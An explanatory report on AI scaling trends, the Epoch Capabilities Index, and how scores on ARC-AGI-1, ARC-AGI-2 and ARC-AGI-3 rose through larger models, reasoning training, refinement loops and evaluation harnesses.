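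Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, agrees that when a model can already solve a task with enough test-time compute, supplying that compute often seems cheaper than training the model further. But Epoch thinks that Ord overstates the long-term cost, because the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The fall in the price of high ARC-AGI-1 scores in the year after o3 is an extreme example. Epoch adds that Ord's comparison is based on little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning can also raise p in the formula above from zero, so that a model succeeds at tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of test-time compute.

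In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (late 2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to compare recipes for reasoning training. They fitted S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off. Most changes to the recipe affected only how fast a model approached its final level, but a few changed that level. With a stable recipe, the researchers could predict the result of a 100,000-processor-hour run from its early stages. Reasoning training therefore seems to have ceilings, but each is specific to a recipe, base model and set of problems.

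### Data, power, chips and money

Hoffmann's results also suggest how much text further pretraining would need. By the main estimate, a model with 10 trillion parameters makes the best use of computation when trained on about 216 trillion tokens, over 150 times what Chinchilla used. The method with the faulty fit gives over 1,400 trillion for the same model.

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can add images, video and synthetic text, or train on the same text more than once, but none of these is a perfect substitute for new writing.

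In a broader estimate from August 2024, Epoch estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4. It considered electric power and advanced chip supply the tightest constraints, and thought a company would have to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Under Hoffmann's rule, a run of that size would need about 850 trillion tokens, so a great deal of the data would have to come from sources other than public text. The estimate came out a month before o1 and so covers a single large training run, but reasoning training and everyday use now compete for the same chips.

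Money may run out before any physical resource does. If halving the reducible loss takes 100 times the computation, then at constant prices a company that has spent $100 million on a training run would have to spend $10 billion for the first halving and $1 trillion for the second. Cheaper chips and better algorithms reduce these sums, but they would have to improve very quickly to cancel a factor of 100. The AI100 panel described this cost ceiling on pretraining in November 2026.

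### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks are a poor way to track progress over several years, because models go from failing them to scoring almost perfectly. Epoch AI therefore introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025, based on joint work with researchers at Google DeepMind. It combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. The index covers both base models and reasoning models, so it measures capabilities regardless of the methods developers used to achieve them.

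The index works like a school exam in which different pupils answer different questions. Each model has a capability c, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s. The expected score is

```
score = 1 / (1 + e^(-s × (c - d)))
```

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an index value of 130 would score 2%, one at 140 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 88% and one at 170 would score 98%. Statistical software finds the values of c, d and s that best fit all the known results at once. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they took.

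The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum. Each new result can slightly shift older models' scores. The set of benchmarks also changes, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the index had just begun to use seven more. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

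Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year, but unevenly. Their record hardly moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then rose by 11 points in a year, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The margins of error are several points wide, but these figures don't suggest that non-reasoning models were stalling in 2024.

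If the trend has changed since then, it has sped up. Claude Fable 5 held the record in June 2026 with 162.5. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, ahead of the previous record of 169 for GPT-6 Astra, and later that month Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new leader. Extending the 14-point trend would have given about 168 for November. The record has instead risen 11 or 12 points in the five months since June, about twice the usual pace. A few releases are not enough to establish a new trend, especially when Epoch re-estimates the scores in between. But the scores show no sign of the slowdown one might have expected if the cheap increases in reasoning training had run out.

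This curve has time on its horizontal axis, unlike Kaplan's and Hoffmann's. Over these years companies spent more, collected better data and invented new training methods, and the index doesn't show how much each contributed. It could rise steadily even if returns to computation were diminishing sharply, as long as spending grew fast enough to make up for them.

### What a ceiling would look like

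On a loss curve, a ceiling would appear as larger models doing worse than the fitted formula predicts, by a growing margin. Levelling off toward E wouldn't count, because the formula already predicts that. Researchers would also have to rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings such as the learning rate for each size of small model, but they got an accurate one with 256. Large models are less sensitive to their settings, so bad settings are a less likely explanation for them.

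On a task curve for base models, the sign of a ceiling would be a value of E0 that stayed clearly above zero as developers trained larger models. It would have to be larger than mistakes in the answer key can explain, since a model can't be expected to match wrong answers. For reasoning training, the sign would be a final level that no known change of recipe or base model could raise. For test-time compute, it would be a group of solvable problems that a model never solved in an enormous number of attempts. Even then, the ceiling might apply only to that model, and more training could remove it.

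The Epoch index has no maximum score, so the only sign of a ceiling would be a slope that shrank over several record-setting models while companies kept spending more. The index would also need new, difficult benchmarks. Without them, the best models would all score close to 100% on each benchmark, and it would be hard to tell whether the models had stopped improving or the tests had become too easy.

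A cost ceiling would be visible in what companies choose to build. GPT-4.5 is probably the closest example so far. Its score fit the trend for non-reasoning models, so by this measure pretraining was still working. But o1, a reasoning model, had scored 5 points higher two months earlier, and developers had found that reasoning models were a better use of their money.

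## What raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In 2020 the best AI system solved about a fifth of ARC-AGI-1's hidden puzzles. By December 2026 the best system had solved more than nine tenths of the hidden puzzles in the harder ARC-AGI-2, on modest hardware. Developers had both enlarged their models and found new ways to use them, but at several points only one of these changed. Larger base models alone account for little of the rise. Most came from reasoning training and from methods that use more computation on each puzzle, though these methods worked far better with strong models than with weak ones.

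### Test sets and human scores

An ARC score is hard to interpret without knowing which puzzles the system was tested on. Anyone can download the public evaluation set, so its puzzles may be in a model's training data. ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private set, but it has to send those puzzles to companies' servers when it tests their models. The private set never leaves the contest's offline computers. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) lists 100 semi-private and 100 private puzzles for ARC-AGI-1, and 120 public evaluation, 120 semi-private and 120 private puzzles for ARC-AGI-2.

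Chollet and colleagues report that two people scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks and together solved all of them. In a New York University study, online workers averaged about 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set. For ARC-AGI-2, between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each task, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. The "100%" often quoted as the human score on ARC-AGI-2 therefore describes the group's combined result, while individual testers averaged about 60%.

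### Larger models without a new method

The program that won the first ARC contest, in 2020, contained no neural network. Its developer, who competed as icecuber, wrote many grid operations by hand, such as cropping and reflecting. The program tried chains of these operations and kept the ones that turned every example input into its output. It solved about 20% of the private tasks. Together, that year's entries could have solved 49%, which suggests that brute force could solve about half of ARC-AGI-1.

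In early 2024, the best score by any method on ARC-AGI-1 was about 34%, according to ARC Prize. Base models did far worse despite their enormous growth, rising from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o. The much larger GPT-4.5 scored about 10% on the semi-private set in early 2025.

This is what Chollet's argument predicted for pretraining. Scale did have some effect, since scores rose from 0% to 10%, but at that rate no affordable base model would have come close to the two people's scores.

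### Program sampling

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research showed how much more GPT-4o could do with the same weights. Earlier tests had asked the model to write out the answer grid. Greenblatt had it write Python functions instead, about 8,000 for each puzzle. The procedure went roughly like this:

1. The prompt contains the example grids and some worked solutions to other puzzles. The model reasons about the rule, then writes a function that is supposed to carry it out.
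2. The software repeats this thousands of times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the functions differ.
3. The software runs every function on the example inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs.
4. For the most promising failures, the model sees what its function produced and tries to repair it.
5. The functions that reproduce every example run on the test input, and the most common results become the answers.

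The main advantage of a function over a grid is that software can check it against the examples, as Jeremy Berman explains in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. Nobody can tell whether an answer grid is right without knowing the answer. If a model misunderstands the L-shape puzzle and writes a function that fills only the gaps in the top row of each square, that function fails on the examples and the software discards it. However, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) point out in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* that a function can reproduce all the examples and still be wrong on the test grid.

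Greenblatt reported 50% on the public evaluation set, and ARC Prize measured 43% on the semi-private set. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the semi-private set when it wrote grids directly. The model was unchanged, so the whole difference came from the method and the extra computation at test time.

### Test-time training

Unlike Greenblatt's method, the best entries in that year's contest adjusted the model's weights for every puzzle. The winning team, the ARChitects, fine-tuned a pretrained model with about 8 billion parameters to write grids as text. Their system then trained the model again on each test puzzle.

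A puzzle has only a few example pairs, so the system has to make its own practice questions. With three pairs, it can use each pair in turn as a question whose answer it knows and the other two as examples, which gives three practice questions. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each question. Swapping the colours gives more, because most rules still hold when, for example, every light-blue cell becomes red. With ten recolourings there are 3 × 8 × 10 = 240 practice questions. The system briefly trains the model on these by gradient descent to adjust it to the puzzle, then undoes the adjustment before the next puzzle.

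The adjusted model writes its answer one cell at a time. Where more than one value is plausible, the system follows several options, and it drops any unfinished grid whose probability falls below a cut-off. If the cut-off is 10%, at most ten finished grids can survive, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The model then calculates the probability of each surviving grid in several rotated and recoloured views. This helps to pick out the right answer, which should be likely in every view, because mistakes are often likely in only one.

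The ARChitects scored 53.5% on the private set, up from a previous best of 33%. A rival team, MindsAI, reached 55.5% but didn't publish its code, so it couldn't win a prize. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT measured the effect of test-time training more directly and found that it made fine-tuned models up to six times as accurate on ARC puzzles.

The contest limited computation, so it is hard to attribute this jump to scale. ARC Prize also ran a leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, where entrants could use commercial models and about 1,000 times as much computation. ARC Prize reports that, to the organisers' surprise, scores there only kept pace with those in the offline contest. Berman led ARC-AGI-Pub in December 2024 with 53.6% on the semi-private set, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write and revise Python programs. The same model had scored about 14% when it wrote grids directly.

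### Reasoning training and o3

Two weeks after Berman's result, o3 scored 75.7% and 87.5% on the semi-private set. OpenAI's earlier o1-preview had scored about 18%. Some analysts believe that OpenAI built both models on a base about the size of GPT-4o, though OpenAI has never confirmed this. If they are right, nearly all of the rise from 5% came from reasoning training and test-time compute. Training on public ARC tasks may also have helped o3.

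Both of o3's scores were below those of the two people who had taken the private test. The lower o3 score cost about $27 a task at list prices, but Berman puts it at $200 a task in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*.

That 2025 post describes Berman's return to the test with a newer reasoning model, xAI's Grok 4. The system kept the same overall design but wrote its candidate rules in plain English instead of Python. It scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, up from 53.6%, at $8.42 a task. That is about 25 times cheaper than o3 by Berman's estimate, but only about 3 times cheaper at list prices. Because Berman changed the model and the language together, the two scores don't show how much each change contributed.

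### ARC-AGI-2 and refinement loops

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 with puzzles chosen to resist brute force, and scores fell almost to zero. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April solved a little over half of ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks but only about 3% of ARC-AGI-2's.

By December, NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, had won the offline contest with 24.03% on the private set, at about $0.20 a task. The team refined the ARChitects' approach. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a large supply of synthetic puzzles, then adjusted it to each test puzzle. It outscored far larger models, though not the newest ones.

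Other teams built refinement loops around commercial models. A refinement loop repeats three steps:

- **Propose.** The model writes a candidate rule, usually as a program.
- **Check.** The software applies the rule to the example inputs and records which cells came out wrong.
- **Revise.** The model sees its rule and the errors, and writes a better version.

Greenblatt's method included one round of revision but relied mainly on a huge number of fresh attempts. A refinement loop gets more out of each attempt, because the model can use a nearly correct rule to guide its next one. Imbue (2026) keeps a population of candidate programs for each puzzle and creates new ones from them, using a process modelled on biological evolution. When a rule is in English, as in Berman's second system, the system has to call a model again to apply the rule before the software can compare the grids.

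The best-known result of this kind came from the company Poetiq. Its system has the model write code, runs and corrects that code, and combines several independent runs (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*). On the semi-private set, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31 (ARC Prize, 2025). Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about twice the cost.

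Reasoning models do a similar kind of refinement within their chains of thought. On one ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro generated 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version designed to think for longer, generated 138,000. ARC Prize expected companies to build more of this refinement into their models, and over the next few months they did.

| Semi-private ARC-AGI-2 result | Date | Score | Cost per task |
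|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's system | December 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| Johan Land's system | February 2026 | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |

At the start of February, the system described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) had the top verified score. It collected many candidate answers and then judged the reasoning behind them. Later that month, Deep Think beat it by nearly 12 points at about a third of the cost, without a special system built around it. By then the best model also scored well above the average human tester. IntuitionLabs reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reached 83.3% in March.

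Some higher scores from 2026 are on the public set and don't belong in the same table. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Imbue's system solved 95.1% of the public evaluation tasks at $8.71 per task. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) got 87.8% at $3.98 per task with the same model by sampling many answers and looking for agreement among them. According to the paper, the models may have seen the public puzzles in pretraining. But both systems used the same model on the same tasks, so the 7-point gap is a fair sign of how much the method built around a model can affect its score.

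### The ARC-AGI-2 Grand Prize

The Grand Prize remained unclaimed despite the commercial results, because a winning system has to run offline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set the target at 85% on the private set within the contest's computing limits, and required winners to publish their solutions. In each run, a system has 12 hours on four NVIDIA L4 chips, each with 24 gigabytes of memory, to attempt the 120 private and 120 semi-private tasks together.

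Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private set. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that this earned the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Three other teams passed 85%, and the four shared a $150,000 bonus, according to Faisal. The fixed hardware and time limit cap the cost, so Chen's run probably cost little more than the $0.20 a task that ARC Prize calculated for NVARC. At that price, Chen's system beat the average human tester by about 30 points.

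Early news reports give Chen's score but don't explain how the system works. Faisal credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could describe almost any system in this history. Until other researchers analyze the published code, it isn't clear how much of the jump from 24% came from a better open model and how much from Chen's method.

Nguyen and Trinh's 189 test runs under the same limits show in detail what a team can do with this hardware. One of their models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, is a reasoning model with 27 billion parameters. On the four chips it generates about 490 tokens a second, or 21 million in 12 hours. Some tasks have more than one test grid, so there are about 340 grids to solve. That leaves about 62,000 tokens per grid, which is enough for one long attempt but not two.

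Nguyen and Trinh made the model stop and answer when it had thought for too long. They also had it try every grid once before trying any a second time. After each answer, the model wrote a Python program for the same rule, and if the program reproduced the examples, the system could use the program's output as a second answer. The semi-private score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%. Part of the gain came from fine-tuning the model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, but most came from the changes to how they ran it.

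Extra training data gave Nguyen and Trinh only a modest gain. They trained NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model further on 1,920 real ARC tasks, which raised its average semi-private score from 28.96% to 31.72%, and better scheduling brought it to 33.06%. They also generated 95,993 synthetic tasks and checked that each task's examples ruled out the most similar rules, but adding these tasks didn't improve the average.

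Their best result, 56.67%, came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model is divided into many small "expert" networks and uses only 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters per token. This makes it fast, but its total size makes it hard to fit into memory, so they removed many of the experts. They first cut those that mattered least on code, then adjusted the selection based on which experts the model used on ARC training tasks.

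### Was it the model or the method?

Sceptics see this record as a failure of pretraining, which hardly raised scores until developers added other methods. Defenders of scaling reply that nearly all the later systems were built on a pretrained model, apart from a few very small networks trained only on ARC puzzles, and that developers then scaled up the new methods too. Both descriptions are accurate. Cases where either the model or the method stayed the same help show what produced the gains.

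New methods often raised scores substantially with the same model. GPT-4o went from 5% to 43% on the ARC-AGI-1 semi-private set with program sampling, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 31% to 54% on the ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set with Poetiq's loop. But these methods also used far more computation. Poetiq's loop cost 38 times as much per task as the model alone, so one could count its gain as scaling at test time. Nguyen and Trinh's 17-point gain with Qwen3.8-27B is harder to explain that way, because the hardware and the 12-hour limit didn't change.

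A better model could make just as much difference to a given method. SOAR, a system in which a language model writes programs and then trains on the results of its own search, solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* reports that developers at Trelis spent three months extending SOAR to ARC-AGI-2 with models small enough for the contest, and scored 1.67% on the semi-private set, or two tasks out of 120. Poetiq's loop also had a model write and correct programs, but with Gemini 3 Pro it solved more than half. The two systems differed in many other ways, including their budgets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

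*Continual-ARC* (2026) compares models more cleanly because each had to give a single answer to the same selection of public ARC tasks, with no loop around the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 32% at medium effort, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 91%.

These results are compatible because the benefit of program sampling depends on how often the model writes a correct program. If a model writes the right program for a puzzle once in every 1,000 tries, the chance that at least one of 8,000 samples is right is over 99.9%. For a weaker model that succeeds once in a million tries, the chance is 0.8%. The model and the sampling method are therefore each of little use on this puzzle without the other. ARC Prize similarly wrote in 2025 that refinement loops still need a model whose knowledge covers the kind of task in question.

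This supports the defenders only up to a point, because a better model isn't always a larger one. Nguyen and Trinh report that Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% on the semi-private set, at $0.45 a task, when ARC Prize tested it without the contest's time limit. Less than a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had led all commercial models with 37.6% at $2.20 a task. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but Opus 4.5 almost certainly has many more than 27 billion parameters. Better training must have made up the difference. Test-time compute also matters for the small model, which scored only 22.8% at its lowest reasoning setting.

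The defenders' best evidence is how quickly commercial models improved on ARC-AGI-2. Reasoning models' scores on the semi-private set rose from about 3% to 84.6% in ten months, and the companies announced no change of method as large as the one that produced o1. They seem to have improved and scaled up what they already had. A sceptic can answer that the companies disclose little about their training, which may have included many puzzles like ARC's.

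In December 2025, ARC Prize said that engineering was the main obstacle to reaching the 85% target on this format, and that a lack of science and ideas was the obstacle to reaching it efficiently. A year later, four teams had reached the target within the contest's limits. Either they found such ideas or engineering was enough for efficiency too, and Chen's code should help show which.

A company could settle more of the dispute by giving base models of several sizes the same reasoning training, with nothing resembling ARC in it, and publishing all the scores, but none appears to have done so.

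## ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over how to run it

In ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to find the evidence by playing small games without instructions, whereas an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle provides all the evidence at once. Leading models scored below 1% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, and almost 100% a little over five months later. All of them were reasoning models running inside a harness, so these results concern current methods defined broadly enough to include both. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise is due to the harness.

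### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move at a time. A game can offer up to five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. The player is told which controls are available but not what they do. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt for AI models, which *ARC-AGI-3* prints in full, tells them that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win, but not what counts as winning.

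Each game is a series of levels, and the public games have six to ten. The first level is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. In a public game called ls20, pressing keys at random wins the first level about once in 355 tries. For harder levels, the designers wanted random play to succeed less than once in 10,000 tries.

The two earlier tests measured whether a solver could infer a rule from examples. ARC-AGI-3 players still have to infer rules, but they also have to explore by choosing moves that reveal how the game works. They have to decide what to aim for, plan a short route to it, and change the plan when something unexpected happens. For instance, a player who presses a key and sees a block slide left has learned something about the controls, but still doesn't know whether sliding the block is useful.

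The games rely only on core knowledge priors. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys, and green never means "go". To keep the games different, ARC Prize compared the programs that solve them. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private, and 55 are private and reserved for the contest.

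### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize recruited members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco and paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game. A game qualified only if at least two of them, working separately, finished every level the first time they played it.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the human score as 100%. As with ARC-AGI-2, this means that every game can be solved by some people, though not necessarily by most. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the public games ended in a complete solution. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Using the game logs and ARC Prize's formula, OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

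### The scoring formula

ARC Prize scores players on how few moves they need. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as moves, so a model can think for as long as its budget allows. The formula is

```
level score = min(1.15, human moves / AI moves)^2
              (or 0 if the AI doesn't finish the level)

game score  = the smaller of
              - the weighted average of the level scores
              - the weight of the finished levels / the total weight
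```

"Human moves" is the median number of moves among the people who finished that level. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The overall score is the average across all games.

A model that finishes every level but takes twice as many moves as the human baseline scores (1/2)^2, or 25%, on each level and 25% overall. If a game has five levels, as in the paper's examples, and the model finishes only the first three, those levels carry 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 of the 15 units of weight. The model then can't score more than 40% on that game, however few moves it makes. If it also takes twice as many moves as the human baseline on those three levels, it scores 10%.

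The 1.15 lets a fast level make up for a slightly slow one. (As printed, the formula allows a level score of up to 1.15 squared, or 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.)

ARC Prize adopted this version in April 2026. The original baseline was the second-best player's performance on each level, and no level could score above 100%. The baseline made luck too important, because on at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route. The cap meant that someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100% overall. According to ARC Prize, the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

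Critics of the formula object mainly to the squaring, which makes a player that finishes slowly look like one that can't finish. A reader who sees a score of 25% might assume that the model failed three quarters of the games, when it may have finished all of them. ARC Prize replies that without squaring, a player who needed twice as many moves as a human would get half the credit, and the score would separate near-human play less clearly from much worse play. Both points are reasonable, and publishing the share of levels finished next to the score would address most of the objection.

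The launch scores were low because the models failed to finish most levels, not because scores are squared. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of moves on a level. A model that finished every level just inside this limit would still score 4%, and the launch scores were far below that.

The move limit may matter more than ARC Prize allows. The paper calls its effect negligible because a level played that slowly would earn very little anyway. But players have to finish the levels in order, so a model that runs out of moves on level 2 also loses its chance at levels 3 to 5, which have 80% of the weight.

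### From 0.5% to 30%

The research group Tufa Labs won a preview contest in the summer of 2025 with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games. Its entry trained a small neural network to predict which moves would change the screen, then tried a large number of those moves in search of a winning combination.

Commercial models did worse at the full launch. Of the four in ARC Prize's table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored lowest, at 0.10%. The next releases did not beat that top score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

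Scores began to rise in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. On 24 July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and finished five public games that no model had finished before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 played four of these games at least as efficiently as people.

### What a harness keeps between moves

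Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI, since the model had completed much longer commercial games such as Pokémon FireRed. Its staff reviewed the attempts and found that Sol spent a long time on each move and made little progress. They blamed ARC Prize's harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from long records.

Sol's input included its past moves and the short replies it had written with them, but not the thinking that led to them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

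The harness began dropping old moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 screens at one character per cell. A person needs about 50 moves for one of the longer levels in the public set. On such a level, the harness could drop the model's first moves before the model finished, along with everything from earlier levels.

OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products. One retains the model's earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, has the model summarise old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also wrote about a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game at every move.

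ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. Its testing policy describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model. From one move to the next, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's reasoning in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and it compacts old material. By default, neither harness lets the model run code or search the web.

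### GPT-6 Astra and the December standings

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with both harnesses. It ran each test once at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
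| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score and cut the cost almost in half. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Agent* explains that each reply can contain only one move, so every wasted move means paying for another request. A model that reasons more makes fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness.

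The best run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize's testers cost about $14 for each game they tried plus $5 for each one they finished.

ARC Prize reports that in its Provider Adapter run, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The median includes only people who finished the level, which makes the comparison stricter. By this measure, Astra learned the games more efficiently than a typical successful player, which no AI system had done on an ARC test before. The measure does not include the computation Astra used to choose its moves.

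By December, newer models had gone further:

| Semi-private result | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December standings) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December standings) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December standings) | 81.2% | – |

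The December figures are from Faisal, who also reports that Tufa Labs won the offline contest with 72.56% on the private games. The group had led at the end of June with a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python. Its win suggests that a system can do well without the largest commercial models, although the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

### The dispute over harnesses

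ARC Prize originally held that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need outside help designed for a particular task. A harness can contain a lot of its builders' intelligence. In the extreme case, it could replay recorded human solutions, and ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games this way.

ARC Prize also took harnesses that researchers had built after seeing only three of the public games and tested them on the rest. On a version of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by Alexis Fox and colleagues at Duke University. On bp35, the model scored 0% both with and without that harness. ARC Prize concluded that success with a purpose-built harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games.

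These two results only weakly support that conclusion. The builders hadn't seen tr87 either, so the 97.1% score shows a harness working on an unfamiliar game. And bp35 is one of the hardest public games for people, so the harness may have failed there because the game is difficult rather than unfamiliar. The experiment does show that the same weights can score near 0% or near 100% on one game, depending on the software around them.

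The case against the original harness is that it didn't let models see their reasoning from the previous move, while human testers could remember theirs. Developers train reasoning models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and customers use them that way. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about ARC, so turning them on doesn't help a model the way a list of likely game rules would.

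François Chollet accepted most of this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that models are harder to compare when companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize may also have tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had, which left some doubt about whether the July comparison was fair.

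Chollet's distinction is sensible, but some systems are hard to classify. Zeng and colleagues' harness contains no solutions, yet its method of writing each game's rules as a program suits ARC-AGI-3 very well. The team reports about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Part of that score comes from using the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result. Fox's harness is more general. It lets a model search its complete history by writing code, and a paper on this approach won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition.

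With the Standard harness, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose 55 points in about two months, from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which TNW notes is misleading because the two models used different harnesses. The standard objection to the 99.9% is that it was due to the harness, but that doesn't explain the 55-point rise, since the harness was the same for both models.

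With their reasoning retained and their history compacted, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private ones. The two sets aren't equally hard. ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its April paper but describes them as harder in its current testing policy. Under that policy, though, it expects a system's scores on the two sets to be within 15 points of each other, and the gap here is over 60. The settings removed an obstacle, but most of the ability to play must have come from Astra itself.

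The Provider Adapter result is the better guide to what a customer can get from the model. The Standard result measures the narrower skill of deciding what to write down when the model will forget everything else. That skill is also useful, and models are getting better at it, but we wouldn't normally call a person unintelligent for doing badly at it.

### Astra's symbolic notes

Astra often described a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. ARC Prize considered this one of its most important observations. Gary Marcus took one example, Astra's notes about a hub, as support for symbolic AI.

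Here is an invented note in a similar style:

```
L5 | hub faces E | arms N3 E1 S2 | K1 = turn hub clockwise
   | K2 = lengthen the arm the hub faces
```

Suppose the model's working hypothesis is that the south arm must reach length 4. From the note, it can work out a three-move plan before making any moves. Pressing K1 once will turn the hub from east to south, and pressing K2 twice will lengthen the arm from 2 to 4. Without the rules in the note, it would have to experiment, and the formula penalises every extra move. The note is also tiny compared with a screen of 4,096 cells, so it is easy to carry forward.

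Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July. It translated tasks into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers hadn't seen a model do before. Such an equation might be x′ = 2m − x, where m is the mirror's column, x is the object's column and x′ is the image's column. If the mirror is in column 30, an object in column 26 has its image in column 34.

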